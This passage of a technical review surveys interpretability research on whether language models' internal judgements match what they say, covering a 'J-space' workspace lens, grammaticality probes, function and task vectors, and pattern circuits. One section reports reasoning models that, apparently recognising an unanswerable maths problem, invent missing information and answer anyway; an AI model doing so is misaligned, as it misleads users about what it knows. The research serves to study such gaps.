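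Another possible explanation is that suppression simply harms harder kinds of output. Most of the tasks the model could still do ask for a choice between options or a phrase copied from a passage, whereas most of those it failed require it to produce something new. Suppression also spared the likely next words, so a verdict such as "acceptable" could have stayed in the J-space. The result therefore concerns the steps before the verdict more than the verdict itself. The researchers also did not test whether the model could still explain the grammar.

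Gurnee and colleagues call the surviving tasks automatic, and suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that is independent of the J-space. But then the survival of automatic tasks follows from the definition and is no longer a discovery. It would be useful to predict which tasks will need the J-space, but they acknowledge that they have no general way to do this.

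### Limits of the lens and disputes about the workspace

The J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it showed "photosynthesis" as "phot". A variant with directions for about 12,700 whole words handled longer words much better but sometimes jumped ahead to the answer.

A more serious problem for finding rules is that the lens lists words without the relations between them. For the cat task, it might list "cat" and "digit", but this would not distinguish "contains 'cat' and a digit" from "contains 'cat' or a digit". Natural language autoencoders can express such relations because they describe activations in whole sentences, but they require more compute and their descriptions are more likely to contain invented content.

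The noise in the early layers is also ambiguous. Those layers may contain nothing the model could yet put into words, or they may be too far from the output for the lens to read. To get independent evidence, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the input representations of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they settled sharply on one country or the other, which suggests that something in the network itself changes where the lens begins to work. The researchers still regard the J-space as only an approximation to whatever workspace the model has.

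Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory that inspired it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) generally welcome the comparison with the brain. But Dehaene and Naccache point out that a capacity of about 25 concepts is far above most estimates for human working memory, which are three or four items. The gap was smaller in later tests, in which Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words and the lens showed only about six of them at once, and one or two in any single layer.

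The Eleos AI researchers Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long are unsure about parts of the case for a workspace. They also distinguish access to information from conscious experience, and remain very uncertain about the latter. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic also requested, accepts that the J-space picks out something significant inside models, whether or not it resembles a global workspace, and warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after the results are known. For the study of decision rules, the name matters much less than whether some internal states can influence a model's statements much more than others. The experiments that split each concept into two parts are good evidence that they can.

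Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic's models, but outsiders have begun to check it. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model. The website Neuronpedia provides J-lenses for open models and introduces them with the spider question, which the model Qwen answers without writing any reasoning.

One result may have a simpler explanation. Gurnee and colleagues told models to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, and found "orange" in the lens. In a related replication, other researchers ran a similar test on 14 open models with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. All of them represented a word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Because even the smallest model did this, the researchers suspect a basic attention mechanism rather than the model's awareness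 of its own states. But they measured activations as a whole, so their result does not test whether the J-space has a special role.

### What the account predicts for a decision rule

Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model the cat rule and the rule works outside the J-space. Suppressing the J-space should then leave the model's labels accurate. While the model labels strings, "digit" should either be missing from the lens or, like "Spanish", be present without affecting the output. Replacing "digit" with another word might change the rule the model states but should not change its labels.

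Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the workspace layers hardly affected its ability to name the country, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to name a different one. By analogy, another prediction is that a model whose rule works outside the J-space might readily produce strings that fit the rule but struggle when asked for strings that break it.

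A model may still be able to state a rule that works outside the J-space. The line length entered the J-space as soon as a question called for it. But the length is a fact about one passage, so it is closer to judgement knowledge than to structural knowledge, and the questions did not ask how the model had counted the characters. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the mechanism that brings information into the J-space, so they cannot yet explain why questions brought in the line length but did not lead Haiku to describe its method of addition.

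One possibility is that the model had no internal description of the method. The lens reads activations, but a rule learned in fine-tuning may exist only in the weights, as a way of turning strings into labels. The activations could then represent the label but not the rule. This is less likely for a rule inferred from examples in the prompt, because the model has to compute it during the run, and researchers can sometimes extract it as a function vector, which makes the model perform the same task elsewhere. Nor can this explanation apply to everything learned in fine-tuning, since Plunkett's models could partly report the preferences they had acquired that way.

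The closest tests so far mostly used regularities that Sonnet 4.5 already knew, such as tense, dialect and line width. One exception, based on a suggestion by Dehaene and Naccache, used sequences in which the first word determined the last, so that "violin" at the start meant "river" at the end, with a varying number of words between them. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impaired the model's completions when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. The model may therefore be able to apply a rule to adjacent words without the J-space but need it to apply the same rule across a gap. This test measured only the model's use of the rule. Gurnee and colleagues did not test the prediction directly, which would involve teaching a model a new rule, suppressing the J-space, and comparing the model's labels with its statement of the rule.

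## Probabilities and probes that reveal a model's judgement of a case

Researchers may still be able to find a model's judgement of a particular case when they cannot find its rule. Grammar is a good subject for this because linguists have labelled many thousands of sentences as acceptable or unacceptable.

A researcher can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences, or train a probe to read from its activations whether each one is grammatical. These methods often give different results, so a model can have knowledge about grammaticality that its answers don't reflect.

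### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, set up a comparison between two ways of measuring a model's predictions, which later work has followed. After "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can check whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", or can put the phrase inside a question about which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

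Hu and Levy tested six models, three versions of Google's Flan-T5 and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In two tasks, the models predicted the last word of a sentence or chose between two endings, such as "arrow" and "interview" for "The archer released the". In the other two, they judged sentences one at a time or picked the more grammatical of a pair. Probabilities read directly from the models did at least as well as the models' answers to questions in nearly every comparison. The less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the less its answers agreed with the direct probabilities.

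A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge, because answering correctly also requires following an instruction and knowing what a "good sentence" is. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, imagine a model whose training data never included the word "grammatical". It could have learned the same grammar as any other model and still be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

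The linguist Roni Katzir argues the opposite, that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. Extra time helps people correct some errors, but it doesn't help a model that computes the same probabilities every time it runs. Hu and Levy reply that a model's string probabilities are the better candidate for its competence, and that its answers to prompts are its performance. Their prompts contained no worked examples, which might have helped, and the models they tested are now old.

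### The inarticulate gap

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, provide more recent figures. They tested six families of open models on 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The two sentences in each pair differ in one inflection, as in "The points system acts as a guide" and "The points system act as a guide". Chen and Jumelet scored each model once by its string probabilities and once by asking it to output 1 or 2 for the correct sentence. They call the difference the inarticulate gap:

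gap = accuracy by string probability − accuracy when asked

Despite the name, the gap concerns judgements and not rules, since nothing in the test asks the model to articulate the rule of agreement. The table gives percentages for the largest chat model in each family, averaged over all the languages:

| Model | By string probability | When asked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.2 | 57.3 | 21.9 |
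| TinyAya (3.35B) | 74.6 | 54.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 78.1 | 68.7 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5 | 74.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 82.4 | 80.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 76.1 | 82.3 | −6.2 |

Llama 3 comes close to labelling inputs at chance while assigning higher probabilities to the ones that fit. Gemma 4 scored higher when asked than by string probability, but mostly because chat training had made its probabilities worse. Before that training, it scored 85.6% by string probability and 84.4% when asked. Chat training lowered the string-probability score by more than nine points and the score when asked by only two. A negative gap, where a model scores higher when asked, therefore does not mean that the model articulates more than it knows.

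Model size affects the gap most in languages with plenty of text on the web. In the seven languages with the most text, which include English, Russian and Spanish, the gap fell from 22.8 points in the smallest Gemma 3 chat model to 3.8 in the largest. In the 36 languages with the least text, it was 3.5 points in the smallest model and 4.7 in the largest. The gap is small in these languages because string probabilities were not far above chance either, at about 62% in the largest model, so there was little knowledge that the questions could fail to elicit.

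Part of the gap comes from the question format. Gemma 3 models without chat training, which have had no special training in answering questions, also had a gap. For the seven biggest languages, it was 47.3 points in the smallest model and 7.0 in the largest. For a strong recent model and a widely written language, asking may now work almost as well as measuring probabilities. However, Chen and Jumelet tested only agreement with the subject, and they turned off written reasoning in the models that have it.

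String probabilities can also understate what a model knows. When Chen and Jumelet put a short introduction in the same language before each sentence, such as the German for "This is a sentence in German", accuracy rose, especially in languages with little available text.

### Why probability is not grammaticality

"The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, because the verb should agree with "key". People often make this mistake when a plural noun comes just before the verb. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, compare it with a long, correct sentence about a key too rusty to fit into its keyhole. The ungrammatical sentence is the more probable of the two, by a factor of 146 trillion in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. (Wang and colleagues print this ratio the other way round, apparently by mistake, since their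 argument depends on the ungrammatical sentence being more probable.)

Length explains much of that difference but not every such case. The linguist Richard Futrell (2026) gives an example in which both strings have four words. GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, so the ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable.

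Hu and Wilcox's group explain this with a simple account of how sentences come to be written. A writer has a message m, and either follows the grammar in expressing it (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s adds up all the ways in which it could have arisen:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Suppose that each message has one grammatical wording, that writers make an error with a small probability ε, and that there are K equally likely errors to make. If we ignore other messages that might produce the same words, then:

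P(grammatical wording) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(wording with one particular error) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε / K) × P(m)

Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε. The probability of the message cancels, so the comparison between two sentences with the same message depends only on the error. This justifies using minimal pairs, which differ in one grammatical detail and as little as possible in meaning.

When two sentences express different messages, the probabilities of those messages don't cancel. Suppose ε is 0.05 and K is 50, so that a grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as probable as its ungrammatical version. If keys on tables are a trillion times as common a subject as rusty keys and keyholes, the ungrammatical sentence about the table is a billion times as probable as the grammatical one about the keyhole. Real ratios within a pair can be far smaller than 1,000. In GPT-2, "The keys to the cabinets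 are rusty" is only about 3.25 times as probable as the version with "key", as one might expect for such a common error.

Even a pair that looks minimal can differ in message. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth mostly write about one moon.

Hu and colleagues tested the account on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the difference between them correlated with the difference in people's ratings. The probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from different pairs overlapped heavily. Evelina Leivada and colleagues had treated this overlap as a failure of the models, since people can judge a sentence without seeing the other one in its pair. If Hu and colleagues are right, we should expect the overlap from any good model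 of text, whatever grammar it has learned. In that case, researchers cannot tell from string probabilities whether a model judges single sentences as people do, and have to look at its activations instead.

### How a probe turns an activation into a verdict

Researchers usually probe the activation at the last token of a sentence, typically the full stop, because attention can by then have gathered information from the whole sentence. The logistic probe that Wang and colleagues used multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

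P(grammatical) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h means the sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to give the correct labels as much probability as possible, with a penalty for large weights.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a mass-mean probe, which has no weights to adjust. They averaged the activations of the grammatical sentences (μ₁) and of the ungrammatical ones (μ₀), and took the difference as the probe's direction:

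θ = μ₁ − μ₀

P(grammatical) = σ(θ · h)

They first subtracted an overall average from every activation, so that a score above zero counts as grammatical and a score below zero as ungrammatical.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers. The invented ones below contain two. The average for the grammatical sentences is (1, 1) and for the ungrammatical ones (−1, −1), so θ is (2, 2). For the logistic probe, suppose that training arrives at w = (2, 0) and b = 0:

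| Sentence | Activation | Mass-mean score | Logistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cats licked themselves | (1, 4) | 10 | 2 |
| The cats licked itself | (−1, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| Every child has studied | (1, −2) | −2 | 2 |
| Every child have studied | (−1, −4) | −10 | −2 |

The second number mainly separates sentences about cats from sentences about children. The mass-mean probe gives both numbers equal weight, so it assigns the ungrammatical sentence "The cats licked itself" a probability of σ(2), or 88%, of being grammatical. It misclassifies two of the four sentences but still scores the grammatical sentence higher in both pairs. The logistic probe gives the second number no weight and classifies all four sentences correctly.

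A common measure for single sentences is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the mass-mean probe ranks three of the four possible combinations correctly, so its AUC is 0.75, while the logistic probe's AUC is 1.

### Probes trained on damaged sentences

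To train a probe without using the linguists' test sentences, Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and old books and made damaged copies by inserting up to five random words, deleting up to five, or shuffling five neighbouring ones. For example, "She bursts into tears and walks away" became "She bursts into tears fringe and walks away". As a check, they had Claude Opus 4.6 judge a sample, and it accepted about 94% of the originals and 6% of the damaged copies.

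They trained logistic probes on six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, none of them trained for chat, and chose the best layer using other damaged sentences. They then tested the probes on three human-made English benchmarks, and on benchmarks in six other languages without any further training. For string probability they used the average log probability per token, which reduces the effect of length. The table gives the AUC for Gemma 2 9B:

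| Test sentences | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| English (BLiMP) | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| English (CoLA) | about 0.64 | about 0.80 |
| English (SyntaxGym) | about 0.52 | about 0.69 |
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

With an AUC of 0.79, the probe gets about one comparison in five wrong, but it was not trained on these kinds of error. Dropping random words is a crude way to break a sentence, whereas BLiMP contains contrasts such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". When Wang and colleagues gave the models a few examples and asked for yes-or-no judgements, the probes beat the models' answers on every English benchmark, though the smallest models may have been poor at learning from examples.

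The probe's advantage over string probability was smaller within minimal pairs, where string probability works best. On BLiMP pairs, the probe raised accuracy from 75% to 88% for Gemma 2 9B but hardly at all for OLMo 3 7B. On Dutch pairs, string probability beat the probe in all four models tested. Probes transferred best to other languages when they were trained on English. In one small Llama model, probes trained on the other languages' benchmarks did little better than chance outside their own language.

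A probe trained on damaged text might learn to detect anything that reads oddly. Wang and colleagues checked this with pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but only one is plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". String probability separated these pairs better than the probe did, whereas the probe did better on grammar. The probe's scores correlated only modestly with string probabilities (0.09 to 0.47), so the probe was not just measuring probability.

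### Separating the grammatical from the probable

Low correlation is indirect evidence, because probability and grammaticality tend to go together in the training sentences. Li and Kim studied 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. In one test, they separated the two properties by training each probe on the 20% least probable grammatical sentences and the 20% most probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to classify probable sentences as ungrammatical, and should have scored at chance or below on new sentences. The largest average drop in any model was 3.2 percentage points, and some models improved.

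Li and Kim tested probes trained on grammar on other properties that make a sentence sound acceptable, including plausibility, truth and how easily one can picture the scene. The probes succeeded about 11% of the time, compared with about 56% on other grammatical contrasts. The grammar probe worked about as well after they removed the direction it shared with such properties. It fell to chance when they removed the direction it shared with other grammar probes, which shows that the removal method works.

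Their probes could detect an error when trained on activations at the first wrong word, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump", but not when trained on activations one word earlier.

The accuracy behind these successes is modest. Li and Kim counted a probe as successful if it beat the same probe trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points. In one experiment, they trained probes on example sentences from the linguistics literature and tested them on 67 kinds of contrast in BLiMP. The success rate ranged from 13% in the smallest model to 94% in Qwen3 14B. In the five models with the strongest signals, probes averaged about 67% accuracy on English sentences. These results probably differ from Wang and colleagues' partly because Li and Kim used a simple probe and took the final layer without searching for a better one.

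Within minimal pairs, string probability beat the probe by up to 13 points in small models, while the probe was up to 7 points better in larger ones. In nearly all the models, some kinds of contrast were easier to detect in probabilities and others in activations. Neither method can replace the other, so a researcher who finds no judgement with one should try the other.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

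The standard objection to probing is that a probe could succeed even if the model had not judged whether the sentence is grammatical. An activation contains information about the words in a sentence, and a powerful enough classifier could work out grammaticality from those words. Researchers have several ways to test this objection.

Keeping the probe simple is one precaution, but it isn't enough on its own. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, and with that many weights a logistic probe can usually fit any labels on 1,600 training sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) repeats the usual argument that a linear probe is too simple to learn a task and can only read what a state encodes, which is too strong as it stands. Only the probe's accuracy on new sentences is informative, and those sentences must be properly separate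 from the training data. The same paper, which probes a model's written reasoning, puts all the states from one chain of reasoning in the same data split, so that no probe is tested on a chain it was trained on.

As a baseline, the researcher randomly shuffles the training labels, retrains the probe, and tests it on the true labels. If the probe still beats chance, the experiment has a fault, such as overlap between training and test sentences.

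Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, measure how much the probe can learn by itself. The researcher gives every word a fixed but arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always count as 1 and "lizard" as 0, and trains a probe to predict these labels. The model cannot have computed them, so success must come from the probe memorising words:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

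A probe that scores 90% on the real task and 85% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, so its 90% is not very informative. If it scored 55% on the control, the same 90% would be much better evidence. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) checked their probes this way in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* and also compared them with non-linear probes.

The most convincing reply is that probes transfer to new phenomena. A probe that had memorised which reflexive pronouns go with which nouns would be useless for subject-verb agreement. Li and Kim trained probes on each of 40 kinds of contrast and tested them on all the others. When they left out tests on the same phenomenon, the success rate fell by an average of only 2 to 4 percentage points. Accuracy was higher within a phenomenon, partly because the sentences had similar lengths and shared words, but the signal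 common to different phenomena remained after they controlled for these similarities.

### Numbers that a model compares but misreports

Most small models can convert 5.7 × 10² to 570 and can pick the larger of 570 and 580. But when Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580, the models chose correctly only 50 to 70% of the time (*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*). Logistic probes on the same models' activations picked the larger number with 93.5 to 98.9% accuracy. Mistral 7B answered at chance, while its probe reached 96.4%.

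The researchers also trained linear probes to estimate each number's size, on a logarithmic scale. In the best layer of Mistral 7B, half the estimates were within about 2.3% of the true value in simple test questions, and within about 19% in scientific papers. These estimates were too rough to compare numbers less than about 15% apart. In four of the seven models, the probe that predicts which number is larger did much better on such close pairs, so those models seem to represent the result of the comparison as well as the two sizes.

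This resembles the odd case in which a model can state the rule but not the judgement, although Yuchi and colleagues did not ask the models to state the procedure for converting and comparing the numbers. They found that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B scored poorly because they almost always output the second number.

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on many examples, while the model saw only one in its prompt. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same task, average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%, which closed much of the gap. Adding the probe's error to the training loss raised accuracy to 95%. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, answered 94% of the questions correctly without fine-tuning, and outsiders cannot probe it. The finding may therefore apply mainly to small models that answer immediately.

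### Questions that have no answer

A model may also detect that an input does not fit the task, such as a maths problem that leaves out a quantity or uses an undefined operation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave such problems to five reasoning models and told them to output "I don't know" if information was missing. The models did so for between 17% and 54% of the problems in one set. Otherwise they typically made up the missing information or reasoned in circles until they reached the length limit.

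Probes could tell the flawed problems from sound ones, with accuracy mostly above 80% by the end of the reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognised the flaw and answered anyway. But the models had often written down their doubts by the end of the reasoning, so the probe may have detected a judgement that was already in the text. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning and asked why the problem was unanswerable, many models explained correctly. Because the question implied that there was a flaw, a correct explanation shows only that the model could find it when prompted to look.

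*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) avoids this difficulty by probing six models at the last token of the question, before they have begun to answer. The unanswerable questions were of three kinds: problems that leave out necessary information, questions about a passage that leaves it out, and questions to which nobody knows the answer. Probes transferred well between two sets of maths problems, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.97, and between two sets of questions about passages, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.90. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.47 to 0.52, which is near chance.

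The researchers added a control that grammar studies could also use, a classifier that uses only which words a question contains. It did badly on the maths and passage questions, as expected, because some of those sets pair almost identical texts. But it scored 0.94 on questions that nobody can answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" The near-perfect probe results for those questions might therefore depend heavily on wording, although some signal remained after the researchers removed whatever the words could predict. It is still unclear whether models represent the three kinds of unanswerability separately.

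When a user revealed a problem one detail at a time in conversation, probes trained on single questions failed to detect when the model had enough information to answer. In the later layers of three of the four models tested, they scored between 0.20 and 0.55. New probes trained on conversations reached about 0.93, but the word-counting classifier did just as well. On single questions, Kamiński and colleagues found that using the probe to block answers worked better than not intervening, but not as well as a one-line instruction to abstain when unsure.

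### What a successful probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that a judgement can be read from the activations, but it does not reveal the rule that produced the judgement. The weights of a grammaticality probe contain no explicit rule about subjects or verbs, and Li and Kim acknowledge that they do not know how a model places a sentence on one side of the probe's boundary or the other. If one direction works for agreement, pronouns and much else, it may represent the results of many different rules.

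Likewise, if every test string with a digit in the cat task also contained "cat", a probe could separate True from False perfectly in a model that checks only for digits.

A probe may read a judgement that the model doesn't use. Waldis and colleagues gave models from three families five kinds of yes-or-no question, including questions about grammar, and varied the prompt by putting the instruction before or after the sentence or replacing it with examples. These changes moved probe accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points in either direction at the sentence's own tokens, compared with 2.2 points at the answer's tokens. Across models, tasks and prompts, the accuracy of the model's answers had a slightly negative correlation with probe accuracy at the sentence (−0.15) and a strong positive one with probe accuracy at the answer (0.62). The connection between probe results and answers was closer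 for grammar than for questions about knowledge and reasoning, but a judgement can evidently be present while the model reads a sentence and have little influence on its answer. To find out whether it has any influence, researchers have to change the activations while the model runs.

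## Interventions that recover the rule from a model's activations

If a probe can read a judgement from a model's activations, something in the model must have produced that judgement. Researchers can look for it by copying activations from a run in which the model follows a rule into a run whose input does not prompt it to do so. If the model then applies the rule to new inputs, the copied activations carried information about the rule as well as about the original input.

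### Vectors that make a model perform a task

Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model can output "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that it does this in two steps:

θ = A(S)

output = f(x, θ)

S is the set of examples and x is the new input, here "Corn". The earlier layers compress the examples into a task vector θ, and the later layers apply it to x.

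To separate the two steps, the researchers replaced "Corn" with "Plum" and copied the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and overwrote the arrow's activation at that layer with the copy. This second prompt contained no examples, and the copied vector came from a prompt that did not mention corn. Across 18 simple tasks, models given the vector kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither, they reached only 10 to 20%.

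A task vector can override the examples in a prompt. When the examples paired each letter with the next one in the alphabet but the vector came from a capitalisation task, LLaMA 7B capitalised the letter 77% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the network that carry this information. The attention part of each layer contains several heads, and each head moves its own information between positions. For a task such as finding antonyms, the method works as follows:

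1. Run the model on many prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on prompts with the answers shuffled, so that the paired words are unrelated. The model is now less likely to output "dirty".
3. During such a run, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises.
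4. Do this for every head over many prompts and tasks, and select the heads with the largest average effect.

The effect of one head on one prompt is:

effect = P(dirty, with the head's output replaced) − P(dirty, without the replacement)

If the replacement raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.12, for example, the effect is 0.07. The function vector for antonyms is then the sum of the selected heads' average outputs on antonym prompts:

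v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + āₖ

In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues computed v from only 10 of the 448 attention heads. They added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, at the last token of a prompt without examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and in Llama 2 70B it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. They tested only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restored. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a vector as successfully formed only if it works about as well as the examples do, and GPT-J's vectors do not meet that standard.

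The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence beginning "The word 'x' means", adding the vector raised the share of continuations containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%. But adding function vectors in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that later layers have to process them further. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a procedure in the model and does not carry out the task itself.

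### Rules that do not fit into one vector

Two studies from 2025 found tasks that models can learn from examples in the prompt but cannot perform when a single vector replaces those examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a task vector works like one example blended from all the examples in the prompt. A simplified transformer can learn only a rank-one mapping from a single example, which means the mapping's outputs all lie along one direction.

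This makes it hard to learn a task that runs both ways, such as changing "a" to "A" and "A" to "a". If W turns x into y and y into x, both outputs lie along the same direction, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W again gives x = c²x, so c must be 1 or −1. W can therefore copy its input or reverse its sign, but it cannot swap two vectors in general.

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama 7B, using ten examples:

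| Task | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Upper case to lower case | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Either one, depending on the input | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Antonyms | 0.83 | 0.73 |

On the combined task, the vector led the model to the right letter but not the right case. The researchers explain the success with antonyms by setting c to −1, but this explanation is loose because a model is unlikely to represent "happy" and "sad" as exactly opposite vectors. The result for letters is clearer. The model could follow the two-way rule perfectly when given examples, so a failed transplant does not mean that a model lacks a rule.

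Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found another limit in Google's Gemma 3 models. A simple classifier could identify which of 14 tasks a prompt contained from the activations at almost any token after the first example. But transplanting activations into a prompt without examples generally restored the task only when they came from the colon just before an answer. Transplanting activations from other tokens did almost nothing.

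Some tasks transferred poorly even from that colon. When the task was to count how many of three words were colours or fruits, the vectors recovered less than half of the models' accuracy with 32 examples. When a prompt required different tasks in sequence, the vector usually triggered only the first. Li and colleagues suggest that models spread such tasks over several tokens or layers. The cat rule might transfer poorly for the same reason, since it requires the model to track both a word and a digit.

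### Heads that drive a task and heads that recognise it

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for the same concept vary with how the question is asked. Ideally, a vector for "antonym" would be the same whether the question is in English, in French or in multiple-choice form. The study covered seven concepts, including antonyms, categories and past tense, in four Llama and Qwen models. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when they came from open-ended and multiple-choice questions, so they had almost nothing in common.

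The researchers then looked for heads that represent a concept in the same way in every format. They measured how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of 1,050 prompts, and compared these similarities with a table containing 1 for pairs that shared a concept and 0 for the rest:

concept score = rank correlation between the similarities and the table

An attention head scores highly if its outputs are similar for all antonym prompts, whatever their format, and different for prompts for other concepts. Adding up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector.

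The two methods identified almost entirely different heads, although both kinds were in similar layers. The top five heads for function vectors and the top five for concept vectors did not overlap in any of the four models. The two top-20 lists shared between zero and four heads, depending on the model.

The two kinds of vector also had different effects. In one test, the prompt gave three pairs of antonyms, then two translations from English into French, and then the word "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table gives the token whose probability rose most when the researchers added a vector for antonyms:

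| Prompts that supplied the vector | With a function vector | With a concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49 points) |
| Open questions in French | "su", as in "sucré" (+31 points) | "sweet" (+54 points) |
| Multiple choice in English | An opening bracket (+53 points) | "sweet" (+35 points) |

The function vectors carried the language or layout of their source along with the concept. The concept vectors were more consistent, though partly because the researchers chose the heads for their consistency. The small overlap between the two sets of heads is more informative, since a head could have scored highly on both measures.

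Concept vectors had very little effect when the prompt contained no examples, so they seem able to strengthen a task that the prompt has already introduced but not to start one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect a task that other heads carry out, or that they may be a backup the model does not normally need. The team looked for heads that represent all seven concepts, so it could have missed a head that represents only antonyms.

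This complicates any claim to have located a rule. The network's most abstract representation of "antonym" may not be what produces the antonyms, and the vector that does may represent something narrower, such as "antonym in a multiple-choice question". But when the researchers transplanted activations from one format into another, they again identified the function-vector heads. The heads may therefore be a better candidate for Davies's causal common factor than any one vector they carry.

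*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extended the extraction method from examples to written instructions. Opiełka and colleagues cite it as finding that different prompting methods produce different task representations.

### A circuit for patterns such as ABA

In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues tested whether seven-month-old infants could learn patterns such as ABA and ABB. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) gave language models a written version of the test. Each example had three words, such as "river chair river" for ABA or "river chair chair" for ABB. The model then saw two new words, such as "cloud spoon", and had to supply the third. The words were arbitrary, so their meanings didn't help.

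Yukang Yang and colleagues had identified a circuit for this task, a set of heads that work together in three stages. Abstraction heads turn the words into variables such as A and B. Induction heads predict which variable comes next. Retrieval heads then find the word that the variable stands for, here "cloud" for ABA.

Wessel studied how this circuit develops as examples are added to a prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, accuracy on ABA was 17% after one example and 99% after ten. The circuit could already be identified after one example. The effects of individual heads grew by up to eight times with more examples, but the heads with the largest effects stayed mostly the same.

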